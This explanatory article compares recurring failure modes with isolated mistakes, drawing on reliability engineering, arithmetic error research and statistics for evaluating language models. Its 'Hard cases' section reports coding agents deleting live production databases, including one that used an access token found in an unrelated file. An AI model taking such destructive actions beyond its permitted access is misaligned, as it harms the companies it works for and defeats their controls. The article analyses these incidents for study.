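# Failure modes in AI systems and how they differ from isolated mistakes

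## The terms failure, fault and failure mode, and where they come from

A failure mode is a recurring way in which a system goes wrong. Anyone who knows the failure mode can predict which circumstances will cause it and roughly what the wrong result will look like. The term comes from reliability engineering, which studies how and how often equipment breaks down. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) also use it for recurring errors in their own systems, including large language models, the programs behind chatbots.

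An imaginary chatbot gives two wrong answers. One user asks how many kilometres there are in 40 miles and gets 46.4 instead of 64.4, with two digits swapped. An evaluator testing the system asks the same question fifty more times and then tries other distances, and every answer is right. Another user asks how many days lie between 20 February and 10 March 2028. The answer is 19 because 2028 is a leap year, but the chatbot gives 18. When the evaluator tries other dates, the chatbot is again one day short for nearly every interval that crosses the end of February in a leap year, such as 14 February to 3 March 2032 (17 instead of 18). Its answers for other months and other years are right.

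Both answers are failures, because both fall short of what a user could reasonably expect. Yet the evaluator can do little with 46.4 beyond counting it toward her estimate of how often the chatbot is wrong overall. The leap-year answers let her predict further failures, so she can write a new test question and note the wrong answer she expects before she runs it. She can also warn people who count days for contracts, and the developer can pass such questions to a calendar program or look for the cause. The 46.4 is an isolated mistake because no known description of it predicts further failures better than the overall error rate does. Deciding whether a set of wrong answers is a failure mode in an AI system requires a more careful definition, but most of the words for it are decades old.

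### The engineering vocabulary

Electropedia, the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines failure as the "loss of ability to perform as required" in its entry *failure* (2015). Something can therefore fail only if there is a requirement for it to meet. *Failures and Failure Classification*, a set of lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand from the Norwegian university NTNU, gives the example of a shutdown valve that must close within 15 seconds. If the valve takes 16 seconds, it has failed, even though it did close.

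Electropedia defines a failure mode as the "manner in which failure occurs". The relay has two obvious failure modes, failing to open and failing to close. A failure mechanism is the physical, chemical or logical process that leads to the failure. Too strong a current can weld the contacts together, so that the relay no longer opens. A return spring can weaken with fatigue, and dust or corrosion can get between the contacts. The effect is what the failure does to everything around the relay. If the relay controls a motor and fails to open, the motor keeps running after someone presses the stop button. In a different circuit, the same failure mode might do no harm.

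A failure mode is easily confused with the mechanism behind it. A maintenance standard of the US Department of Energy, DOE (1993), limits the failure mode to what happened, "as opposed to what caused it to happen". Lundteigen and Rausand note that many data sources list causes as failure modes anyway. The same mistake is easy to make with chatbots. "One day short across the end of February" is a failure mode, while "too few leap years in the training text" is a guess about its cause, which could be wrong even if the description is accurate.

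Engineers use these terms most systematically in failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a procedure that the US armed forces set out in 1949 and that spacecraft builders and car makers later adopted. Analysts go through a design part by part, listing each part's function, the ways it could fail to perform that function, the possible causes, and the effects at each level up to the whole system. In one textbook example, the part is a rubber sealing ring in an aircraft's brakes, and the failure mode is a leak between two hydraulic channels. Pressure drops in the main brake hose, the left wheel does not brake, and the aircraft drifts sideways on landing. The analysts then rate how severe the outcome is, how probable it is, and how likely it is to escape notice. In the classic version, they multiply the three ratings into a "risk priority number", which helps them decide what to redesign first.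 They can do all this before any part has broken because a sealing ring has one known function and only a few ways of failing at it, but a chatbot has no comparable list of parts and functions.

### Random and systematic failures

Safety engineers distinguish random hardware failures from systematic failures, a distinction that at first sight resembles the one between the two chatbot answers. IEC 61508, the IEC's standard for functional safety, covers systems that must work to prevent harm, such as an emergency shutdown. Ladkin (2018) quotes the relevant clauses in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a post to a mailing list on system safety. A random hardware failure is a failure "occurring at a random time" because the hardware has degraded. A systematic failure is "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the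 operating procedures, the documentation or something similar can eliminate it. Electropedia's entry *systematic failure* (2014) uses the same wording.

The notes to these clauses explain what the difference means in practice. A technician can replace a worn-out relay with a new one of the same type, but if the designer chose the wrong relay, the replacement will fail in the same way. An engineer can also cause a systematic failure deliberately by simulating its cause, which nobody can do with wear because it causes failures at unpredictable times.

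The standard treats random failures, rather than systematic ones, as predictable. When many components wear out at different speeds, engineers can forecast the failure rate quite accurately, though not when any one unit will fail. They can't forecast a rate for systematic failures because they can't easily foresee the events that lead to them. But a systematic failure can be predictable in another sense, since an engineer may know exactly what triggers a design flaw without knowing how often customers will trigger it. The leap-year error is predictable in this second sense.

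The safety standard's distinction between random and systematic failures, however, does not separate the chatbot's two answers. Ladkin warns that "random" in the standard has little to do with the statistical meaning: "It means that your kit breaks." Every other failure of a safety-related system counts as systematic. No hardware broke when the chatbot produced 46.4, so that answer would count as systematic, like the leap-year error. The idea of a defect that causes failures only when triggered still applies. Lundteigen and Rausand explain that a systematic fault repeats whenever the triggering condition is present, and that if the trigger occurs at random, one can argue that the failures are random too. An evaluator who hasn't found the trigger may therefore mistake a failure mode for a series of unrelated errors.

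### From fault to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard account of how a defect in a computing system becomes a failure. It describes a chain from fault to error to failure.

Suppose a programmer writes a calendar program that assumes February always has 28 days. That assumption is the fault. It lies dormant until a request that spans the end of February 2028 activates it and the program stores a wrong number in memory. Avižienis and colleagues call this an error, meaning a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. The program fails if it shows the number to the user, but not if it overwrites the number before anyone needs it. The calendar's failure can then act as a fault in another system, such as payroll software that takes its day counts from the calendar program and underpays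 someone as a result.

Avižienis and colleagues classify failure modes by several criteria, including whether the content or the timing is wrong and whether the system signals the problem. The leap-year answer is an unsignaled content failure, which is worse than an error message because nothing on the screen warns the user.

They also call a fault "solid" if its activation can be reproduced and "elusive" if it can't be reproduced systematically. They write that most faults remaining in large, complex software are elusive, because they depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests. So although fifty correct repetitions make it likely that the 46.4-kilometre figure was a one-off, they can't rule out some unusual condition that the evaluator did not recreate.

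In the IEC's dictionary, a failure results in a fault, whereas for Avižienis and colleagues the fault comes first. A relay, in the IEC's sense, fails at a particular moment and is in a faulty state from then on. The order used by Avižienis and colleagues suits software better, because a software defect is usually present long before anything goes wrong. For an AI system, a fault is therefore a defect in the system or its setting that can lead to failures. "Error" has a looser everyday meaning in work on AI, where it usually refers to the wrong answer itself.

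### Errors and mistakes in people

People who study language learning and arithmetic have met the same problem in humans. In 1967 the linguist S. Pit Corder distinguished learners' errors from their mistakes. The University of Birmingham's *Errors and second language acquisition* explains to language tutors that errors result from deficient knowledge, while mistakes are occasional slips by learners who know the correct form. For example, one student might write "goed" in every essay, while another writes "went" nineteen times and "goed" once, at the end of a long exam. Both have written the same wrong word, so a tutor has to look at their other essays to know which student needs a lesson on irregular verbs. James (1998) later added the student's own reaction as evidence, classifying as slips the wrong forms that students readily find and correct when they check their work.

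Arithmetic allows a sharper version, because a wrong method can be written out in full. Brown and Burton (1978), in *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, set out to explain why a student makes a mistake as opposed to simply identifying it. The worked cases are in an earlier report, Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*. One concerns this subtraction:

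15300 − 9522

The correct answer to 15300 − 9522 is 5778. Some pupils write 14222, which is what they would get by taking the smaller digit from the larger in every column, no matter which is on top. From the right, the columns give 2, 2, 2 and 4, and the leading 1 has nothing below it. A pupil can therefore reach an answer that looks like a wild guess without making any slip in carrying out the rule. The same rule gives 46 for 63 − 29, which Ben Zeev uses as an example of what students invent when they get stuck. It gives the right answer to 68 − 25, because every upper digit is the larger one. So anyone who knows the rule can predict which problems the pupil will get wrong and what the wrong answers will be.

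Brown and colleagues describe a boy whose teacher spent much of a school year believing that his arithmetic was random. They thought so too, until they noticed how many ones his answers contained. Whenever a column added up to ten or more, he wrote down the digit to be carried and forgot the units digit. When a word problem required him to add 2975 and 1828, he answered 3191 instead of 4803. The teacher saw only the final number and concluded that he had trouble with word problems as well, though he had understood the problem and set up the sum correctly.

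A rule can fit every answer seen so far and still be wrong. Brown and colleagues built BUGGY, a computer game that simulates a pupil with a faulty procedure, which teachers try to identify. One team saw 17 + 5 = 13 and tried two similar problems. They decided that the "pupil" was adding the carried digit to the units digit. On this rule, 7 + 5 makes 12, the carried 1 is added to the 2 to make 3, and the 1 already in the tens column makes the answer 13. BUGGY then tested them on 21 + 39. The team's rule gives 51, but the program's answer was 15. Adding all the digits regardless of column gives 13 in the first problem and 15 in the second. The team's own test problems had been too similar to the first example to reveal the difference.

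Children do follow faulty rules consistently, but this leaves a good deal of their wrong arithmetic unexplained. Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, could draw on thousands of pupils' tests. They accepted a "bug", their word for a precisely defined faulty procedure, only if it generated the answers to an entire test, and they treated unsystematic errors separately, as slips. The model in *Errors in Children's Subtraction* accounted for about two-thirds of the errors that ten-year-olds made on over 1,500 problems, excluding those caused by wrongly remembered number facts. Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, report that programs of this type had been unable to diagnose roughly half of the children they analysed. Some of those children may have followed rules that the programs didn't contain, or switched between rules, and some were probably careless.

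Finding the rule also doesn't settle where it came from. Brown and VanLehn suggest that a pupil with an incomplete method improvises when a step seems impossible, such as taking 1 away from 0. *Errors in Children's Subtraction* instead starts with rules for correct subtraction and derives the errors by leaving some out or bringing in rules from other arithmetical tasks. A teacher can recognise the smaller-from-larger habit without choosing between these explanations, much as an electrician can report that a relay won't open before anyone has checked the contacts.

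### How a language model produces an answer

Developers usually train a chatbot's language model in two broad stages. They first train it on a large body of text. The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, often billions, and training gradually changes those values so that the model gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In the second stage, people or other programs score the model's answers, and developers use this feedback to adjust the values further so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely.

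When a user types a question (the prompt), the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. This drawing, called sampling, is why the same prompt can give different answers. Suppose that in the leap-year question, the model assigns 65 percent probability to the wrong number, "18", and 30 percent to the right one, "19", at the point where the number belongs. Of a hundred runs, or complete attempts at the same prompt, about 65 will then give the wrong number and about 30 the right one. In the kilometre question, the wrong digits might have had a chance of one in a thousand. An evaluator cannot tell from a single run which of these situations she is in, so she has to repeat the question and measure whether the wrong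 answer comes back often enough to count as recurring.

Unlike the calendar program, the model has no line of code about the length of February that a programmer could correct. If it regularly answered one day short, the error would come from its adjusted values together with the text of the prompt.

Requirements are harder to specify for a chatbot than for hardware. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a pump that must deliver between 100 and 110 litres per minute. Its possible failure modes follow from that requirement: no output, too little, too much, or too much fluctuation. A chatbot's answer about a number of days or kilometres can also be checked against a right answer. But people also ask chatbots to summarise a lease, comment on a poem or advise them about a quarrel with a sister, and no developer can specify in advance the correct response to every such request. Avižienis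 and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with conventional software. A system can comply with its written specification and still be unacceptable to its users, and people sometimes recognise the problem only from its consequences, so failures "can be subjective and disputable". If a chatbot's summary of a lease leaves out the clause on repairs, one evaluator may mark it as a failure and another may call it a reasonable choice in a short summary. Evaluators have to agree on whether such an omission is a failure before they can count how often the failure happens.

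## What makes a set of errors a failure mode

Once evaluators agree on what counts as a failure, they can collect a chatbot's wrong answers, but they still have to work out which ones belong together. A hundred wrong answers might include thirty leap-year errors and seventy unrelated slips, and someone who reads the seventy for long enough will probably start to see patterns in those too.

### Two published definitions

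*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that searches for a language model's weaknesses by writing its own test questions. The paper defines a failure case as a single test question that the model answers incorrectly, and a failure mode as a recurring, structured pattern of failure cases that share an error mechanism or underlying cause. A failure mode should reflect "how the model fails rather than merely what the input is about". Ten wrong answers about French history are not a failure mode just because they share a topic. If the model gave a king his father's dates in all ten, they would go wrong in the same way, and the same mistake about a Danish king would be part of the same failure mode.

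Huang and colleagues formally treat a failure mode as a subset of the failures their program has collected. This subset leaves out the model's correct answers, so it can't show by itself how often the model fails. For example, 30 errors on 35 leap-year questions would be alarming, but 30 errors on 3,000 would be an error rate of 1%, making leap years one of the chatbot's strengths if it got 10% of all other questions wrong.

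Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, do count the right answers, because they want to know which weaknesses are worth teaching to users. For them, a failure pattern is a description of a group of questions that the model often gets wrong, where "often" need not mean "always". They measure each group with two numbers. If G is the set of questions that fit the description, W the set of all questions the model got wrong, and R the set it got right, then:

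coverage = |G ∩ W| / |W|

error ratio = |G ∩ W| / |G ∩ R|

Coverage is the share of the model's errors that fall in the group. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones.

Suppose the chatbot answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. Sixty of the questions involve a period that spans the end of February in a leap year, and the chatbot gets 30 of those wrong. The coverage of this group is 30/100, or 30 percent, and its error ratio is 30/30, or 1. The chatbot gets 70 of the other 940 questions wrong, or 7.4 percent. It is therefore almost seven times as likely to get a leap-year question wrong as any other.

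The error ratio is the number of wrong answers in a group divided by the number of right ones. It is easily confused with the error rate, the share of all answers in the group that are wrong. An error ratio of 1 is an error rate of 50 percent. Stringham and colleagues set their cutoff at an error ratio of 0.5, or one wrong answer in three, but add that even one in four may deserve a warning in medical diagnosis. The error ratio is of little use without coverage, the share of the model's errors that fall in the group, and coverage is of little use without the error ratio. "Complex problem solving" may cover most of a model's errors but also many right answers, while a description that fits only three questions, all answered wrong, has an infinite error ratio but a coverage of 3 percent.

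Neither number depends on what the wrong answers are. If the chatbot gave thirty unrelated wrong answers to its leap-year questions, both numbers would stay the same, but an evaluator could then predict only that it would fail, not how.

### A working definition

Taken together, the two approaches suggest a definition with four conditions. A set of errors is a failure mode if:

- an evaluator can state beforehand when the failures occur;
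- the error rate is higher there than elsewhere;
- the wrong answers have a common form;
- the failures also turn up in fresh cases, which nobody used in writing the description.

The description of a failure mode has to let an evaluator identify the inputs it covers before she runs the test. She can use a calendar to identify "intervals that cross the end of February in a leap year", but she can't identify "questions that confuse the model" until she has seen the answers.

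Researchers choose how much higher the error rate has to be. Stringham and colleagues use the same cutoff for every group, while *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) requires a group's average error to exceed that of the whole population by a set margin. With either rule, a high rate can be a coincidence. If the 100 errors fell completely at random among the 1,000 questions, an evaluator who looked at 200 random groups of 60 would expect two or three of them to contain at least 12 errors, twice the average. She could then mistakenly report the worst group as a failure mode.

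Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) devised a check for this in *Measurement Under Selection*. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, 160 questions that each asked for a renewal code somewhere in a document full of linked tables. The model got 58 wrong. It missed 65 percent of the questions that took three lookups and 7.5 percent of those that took one. To test whether chance could explain the gap, the researchers shuffled labels such as "three lookups" among the questions and measured the differences again. The real difference was clearly larger, at 67 percentage points in the half of the questions they had searched for patterns and 48 in the half they had set aside. In several of the errors, the model returned the code of a vendor or subsidiary from an intermediate table, as if it had stopped partway. This comes close to meeting all four conditions, though the researchers deliberately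 built the difficulty into the test.

*GH-ESD* (2025), a paper about errors in image recognition, adds a check for whether errors become more likely the better an image fits the description of the failure mode. If a model has trouble with fog, it should miss more pedestrians in thick fog than in haze.

A common form is a weaker requirement than the common mechanism Huang and colleagues ask for. But an evaluator usually sees only the answers, and engineers also define a failure mode separately from its cause.

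Many descriptions that look convincing fail when tested on fresh cases. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 computer science students groups of photos, many of which an image-recognition model had got wrong, and asked them to describe where the model was weak. The researchers could test 136 of the descriptions on other photos, and 51 percent held, meaning that the model's accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower on photos that fitted the description. Even descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 photos on the screen held only 60 percent of the time. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the programs that grouped the photos had picked out a category's failures and left out its successes.

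In *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023) had better results with descriptions written by a language model. They studied CLIP, a model that many image generators use to convert a prompt into numbers. If CLIP converts "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups" into nearly the same numbers, the generator can't draw both correctly. The researchers collected pairs like this, then had GPT-4 describe the general types of confusion and write 82 new pairs from each description. For 12 of the 14 descriptions, CLIP also gave nearly the same numbers to both prompts in at least half of the new pairs.

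An error that fits no such description counts as an isolated mistake, but only provisionally, because someone may find a description later. Huang and colleagues' program for grouping failures left between 31.7 and 50.5 percent of them as outliers, depending on the model. Some of these may be one-offs, and others may be early cases of a failure mode that was still too rare in the data for the program to group. Repantis and colleagues confirmed no pattern on two public sets of test questions, but they note that their samples were small. In simulations of those two audits, the error rates inside and outside the group had to differ by about 36 percentage points in one and 46 in the other for their method to find a real pattern four times out of five.

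### Hard cases

In July 2025, Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* that an AI agent from the coding platform Replit had deleted a company's live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. An agent is a model that can carry out actions as well as write text. On that evidence alone, the deletion was an isolated mistake, however bad. Severity affects how much a company should care about a failure, and engineers using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) rate it separately for that reason, but it doesn't help anyone predict the next failure.

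*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) lists two more deletions of live databases by coding agents. In February 2026 an agent ran a deletion command while working from an outdated record of which systems existed. Fortune (2026) traced the deletion to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. In April an agent at the company PocketOS had a problem with its credentials, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the database. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) describes the Replit and PocketOS cases as structurally similar, because in both an agent doing development work could reach the live system.

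These accounts give a condition that someone can state beforehand and a common form, but no error rate, because nobody counted the sessions in which agents with the same access deleted nothing. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) contains 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 2026. It is useful for finding earlier cases that resemble a new one, but because it lists only incidents, it leaves out the uneventful sessions too. "Agents with access to live systems delete them" is therefore a candidate for a failure mode. A company can still restrict its agents' access before anyone knows the error rate.

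A single prompt that always fails is better described as an extremely narrow failure mode than as an isolated mistake. Suppose the chatbot is wrong about 20 February to 10 March 2028 in every run but right about all the neighbouring dates. No other question fits the description, but further runs of the same question do, and the evaluator can predict their results almost perfectly. A warning would help only people who ask about exactly those dates. The evaluator should check her answer key before reporting the failure, because a wrong key would produce the same results. Huang and colleagues note that ambiguous questions and incorrect reference answers can pass for genuine failures.

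Errors may belong to the same failure mode even when their content differs. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for precedents may get a court case that doesn't exist, and if she asks again, she may get another with different parties and a different year. Both are properly formatted references to sources that nobody can find. An evaluator can't predict the name of the next invented case, but she knows to look up every citation. *The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Dantart in which the rate of fabricated legal citations fell from over 30 percent to under 0.2 percent with a system that retrieves legal sources. That one remedy worked on so many different fabrications suggests that they belong to the same failure mode.

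This kind of generalisation is useful only if the resulting form excludes some errors, since all wrong answers have the form "something false". An invented court case and a real case with the wrong date are different failures, and a lawyer would catch them in different ways.

Finally, a model may be weak everywhere. Stringham and colleagues sorted the mathematics questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, by subject. GPT-3.5-turbo, an old OpenAI model, exceeded the 0.5 cutoff in all five subjects, so the failure patterns covered all of its errors. Learning all five patterns would have taught a user only that the model was bad at mathematics. If it had been equally bad at every subject, knowing a question's subject would not have helped to predict an error.

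Whether a condition has a raised error rate depends on what it is compared with. In MMLU's health questions only two subjects exceeded the cutoff, so on a test that mixes health and mathematics, "mathematics" could well be a condition with a raised error rate. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is harder to assess, because it is equally wrong at every temperature. Its owner has to compare it with another thermometer, and evaluators can likewise compare a model with another model on the same questions.

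### Failure modes and the labels people give them

A named failure mode may reflect something real in the model, or it may only be a convenient way for an evaluator to sort the model's errors. Arbuzov and colleagues distinguish four levels that people often confuse when discussing AI errors. Failure events are the wrong outputs, which researchers group into labelled categories. These categories may approximate latent failure modes, which are real clusters that nobody can measure directly. Interventions are the remedies, such as giving the model a calculator.

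In the leap-year example, the events are the answers of 18 and 17 days, and the label is "one day short across the end of February". The latent mode is whatever in the model's adjusted values makes those answers likely, and the intervention is the calendar program.

Labels depend heavily on who assigns them. Johnson and colleagues showed each of their groups of photos to three people. For the 40 groups that came from specialised search programs, all three people gave the same description for 25 percent of the groups and three different descriptions for 30 percent. Language models also differ: in Tong and colleagues' study, GPT-4 listed 14 types of failure, Anthropic's Claude listed 11 and the older GPT-3.5 listed 8. The results also depended on the source text, with confusion between past and future appearing in only one of the two collections of sentences.

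The number of failure modes also depends on how finely someone divides the errors. *CB-SLICE* (2026) gives the example of an image classifier that does badly on blond men. The classifier may have separate problems with young blond men and with blond men who have rosy cheeks, which a single label would hide.

Some labels don't describe a way of failing. In Wen and colleagues' analysis of programming errors by 14 models, cited by Arbuzov and colleagues, two categories account for 86 percent of the failures on a standard coding test. One, NameError, means that the program used a name it had never defined. The larger one, AssertionError, means that a check in the test failed, so it can include almost any program that runs but gives the wrong result. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists fifteen failure modes, including "incorrect tool invocation" and "cost-driven performance collapse".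 A user could recognise the first from the output, but the second includes a theory of the cause.

Evidence also suggests that some categories correspond to real differences inside models. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) divides reasoning failures into two kinds, "committed" and "persistent", using only the probabilities that a model assigned to the tokens it produced. The paper's predictions about the two kinds held in 20 of 23 combinations of model and task. People still chose to look for two kinds, but they didn't sort the failures by how similar they looked.

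Another test of an error category is whether a remedy removes the errors in it but leaves others. Arbuzov and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which a language model wrote short programs to do its calculations on school mathematics problems. Calculation errors went from 30 percent of the failures to none, and nearly all the remaining failures came from faulty reasoning or from misunderstanding the problem. This result would be surprising if "calculation error" were an arbitrary category.

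Errors with the same remedy can have different causes. According to Arbuzov and colleagues, a program that runs Python code can handle arithmetic, unit conversion, counting, lists and dates. Errors in these areas could be five failure modes or one. The program does the calculation regardless of why the model got it wrong, so its success shows a developer which errors she can treat together but not what causes them.

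### Why a catalogue of failure modes holds for one deployment

Arbuzov and colleagues argue that no finite list of failure modes and their remedies can be complete for a model that people can use for anything. Their proof assumes that open-ended use keeps producing failures that no finite set of remedies for earlier failures can handle. If there were only 50 failure modes, then once all 50 had appeared, every later failure would belong to one of them, and the existing remedies would handle it. That contradicts the assumption, and the same reasoning rules out any other finite number.

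The reasoning is valid, but the supposition already contains most of the conclusion, and the paper doesn't prove that the supposition holds in real use. The result is also about the worst case. A list could miss infinitely many failure modes and still cover almost everything that goes wrong in practice, if the missing ones are rare enough.

Arbuzov and colleagues expect a single deployment to have a manageable list of failure modes. They call a fixed deployment a "patch", which is much narrower than a subject area. It includes the tasks, data formats, users, sources the model can consult, standard for accepting an answer, policy rules, workflow length and time period. Reviewing contracts from one jurisdiction is a different patch from reviewing contracts from several. A change in any of these conditions can alter the list even if the model stays the same. For instance, a hotel's booking chatbot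 with the leap-year error would not show it until late summer 2027 if guests could book only six months ahead.

To estimate how long the list will be, Arbuzov and colleagues assume that the number of failure modes discovered after T observed failures is at most

A + σ ln T

until it reaches a ceiling set by the deployment. A and σ are constants that differ between deployments. They set A to zero and take σ from ErrorAtlas, a catalogue that sorts roughly 10,000 or more failures into 17 categories. Since ln 10,000 is about 9.2, σ comes out at about 1.85. At that rate, a team that doubles the number of failures it has examined will find only one or two new failure modes.

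They then calculate how many remedies a team needs. If the catalogue has C failure modes and the team wants to reduce the error rate at the model's difficult decisions from e to ε, the number of remedies that suffices is

C^(1 − ε/e)

rounded up. With 17 failure modes and a target of half the current error rate, this is the square root of 17, about 4.1, so five remedies are enough. The formula assumes that each remedy eliminates one failure mode and that a few common modes cause most of the errors, in a particular mathematical proportion.

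Arbuzov and colleagues present the finite catalogue as a modelling assumption and its logarithmic growth as an empirical postulate. The number of distinct words in a text grows faster than logarithmically, roughly with the square root of the text's length. If failure modes behaved like words, doubling the number of failures would take a catalogue from 17 to about 24. The published taxonomies don't show which growth rate is right, because each gives only a final count. They also count labels, so a total between 8 and 20 may partly reflect how many categories researchers find convenient.

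ErrorAtlas also combines failures from 83 models on 35 datasets, so it is very different from a catalogue of failures in a single fixed deployment. Arbuzov and colleagues say their assumption could be tested by drawing samples of different sizes from one deployment's failures and plotting the number of distinct modes in each sample. They found no published curve of this kind for any catalogue of language-model errors.

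## Reproducibility and how often an error must recur

An evaluator who suspects a failure mode needs to see the error again. With the leap-year error, she can repeat the question about 20 February to 10 March 2028 word for word, change the wording or the dates slightly, or rerun her whole set of questions a week later and check whether the chatbot gets about the same share wrong. These checks may give different results. A chatbot can fail one prompt every time and answer a nearly identical one correctly every time. It can also get a steady 5 percent of its runs wrong, even though nobody can predict which ones.

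### Errors that appear in only some runs

Suppose a chatbot fails a certain prompt in 5 percent of runs. An evaluator who sees the error once and tries the prompt again will get a right answer 19 times out of 20, and she may conclude that she can't reproduce the error. But if she runs the prompt 200 times, she should expect about 10 failures, and if she runs it another 200 times, she will almost always get between 4 and 16, so she can reproduce the failure rate even though she can't make any particular run fail.

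If the failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure at all in n runs is

(1 − p)^n

If an error occurs in 5 percent of runs, the evaluator needs about 59 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. With 20 runs, she would miss it 36 percent of the time. Three runs are enough for the leap-year prompt, which gave the wrong number in about 65 percent of runs. The kilometre error, which occurs in one run in a thousand, needs about 3,000.

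An evaluator can also use this formula when no run fails. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, so after n runs without a failure she can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For the kilometre question, fifty correct repetitions give an upper limit of about 6 percent, which is still sixty times the rate of one in a thousand.

This arithmetic works only if the runs are independent. Some services cache answers, which means they store an answer and return the copy when the same prompt arrives again. Fifty repetitions would then be one run and 49 copies of it.

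Whether an error is a failure mode depends on how its rate compares with the rate elsewhere, not on a fixed share of runs. Suppose the chatbot fails 5 percent of runs on leap-year intervals and 1 percent on other intervals. Telling these rates apart takes many more runs than seeing the error once. The evaluator needs nearly 300 runs of each kind to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. She should also spread them over many dates, since one date might be unusual.

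### Solving a question once and solving it every time

Researchers use two measures to summarise repeated runs. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k runs is correct, and pass^k is the probability that all k are correct. If a model has answered a prompt n times and c of the answers were right, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

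where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, and is zero if k is larger than n.

The same answers can make a model look perfect or unreliable, depending on which measure a developer reports. If a model answers a prompt correctly in five of six runs, its single-run accuracy is 83 percent. There are 15 ways to choose four of those runs. Pass@4, the share of these choices with at least one correct run, is 100 percent because only one run failed. Pass^4, the share in which all four runs are correct, is 33 percent because only five of the 15 choices leave out the failed run.

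Counting the choices avoids an error that comes from raising 5/6 to the fourth power, which gives 48 percent. On average over many sets of six runs, that method overstates how often four runs in a row would succeed.

The right measure depends on how the outputs are used. A programmer with a good automatic test can ask a model for four versions of a program and keep one that passes, so pass@4 matters to her. If payroll software gets four day counts from a model and uses them all unchecked, all four must be correct, so pass^4 matters.

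### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied these measures to questions that most people find easy. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and other parts of Google, wrote 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has an original prompt and three variants that require the same skill with different names, order or layout. In one family, every picture contains words in coloured letters, and the model has to name the colour of each word's second letter, each word's third letter, every vowel, or each word's second consonant. Four people answered each original prompt with at most pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. They were right 91 percent of the time and typically needed about a minute.

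The researchers then gave every prompt to 18 models six times each, without search or other tools, which made 58,752 runs. They also extended the two measures to whole families, taking four runs on each of the four prompts. Family pass@4 is the probability that at least one of these 16 runs is right, and family pass^4 is the probability that all 16 are. The scores of five of the models, in percent, were:

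| Model | Single run | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass@4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8 | 97.9 | 97.5 | 100.0 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 96.8 | 97.9 | 95.6 | 100.0 | 85.8 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 95.6 | 97.0 | 93.8 | 100.0 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 91.2 | 94.2 | 87.8 | 99.3 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 68.7 | 83.6 | 52.6 | 98.8 | 18.6 |

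All 18 models solved nearly every family at least once. The gap between solving a family once and solving it every time ranged from 7.6 percentage points for GPT-6.2 Astra to 80.1 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Requiring 16 correct answers also magnifies small differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single runs and 29.4 points behind on family pass^4. Refusals caused part of the 29.4-point gap, since one refusal in 16 requests fails the whole family. If refusals had counted as correct, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 67.4 percent instead of 63.0.

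If Gemini 4 Neon had a 96.8 percent chance of being right on every run, whatever the prompt, it would get 16 in a row right only 59 percent of the time. It actually did so 85.8 percent of the time, because its errors recurred on the same few prompts and most prompt families had none.

### Sensitivity to wording and inconsistency between runs

A model can fail a family of four prompts because it always fails one particular wording or because it is inconsistent on all four. If it always solves three of the prompts and always fails the fourth, its chance of getting all four right is zero, whether it answers each prompt once or four times. If it instead gets each prompt right in five of six runs, the chance that one run drawn per prompt gives four right answers is (5/6)^4, or 48 percent. When four of the six runs are drawn per prompt, each prompt has a pass^4 of 1/3, and the chance that all 16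 runs are right is about 1 percent. The drop from the single-draw score (family pass^1) to the four-draw score (family pass^4) therefore measures inconsistency between runs, and it is zero for a model that always answers a given prompt the same way.

Kelly and colleagues define family pass^1 but give no scores for it. They report that, averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model failed in all six runs, and the other half from prompts that it sometimes got right. The probability that four runs on one prompt include both right and wrong answers, which is pass@4 minus pass^4 for single prompts, differs greatly between models. It is 0.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose few errors are nearly all repeatable, and 31 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

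Six runs can't establish that a model always fails a prompt, however. A model that succeeds in 39 percent of runs has a 5 percent chance of failing six times in a row, so it may sometimes succeed on some of the prompts it appeared to fail consistently.

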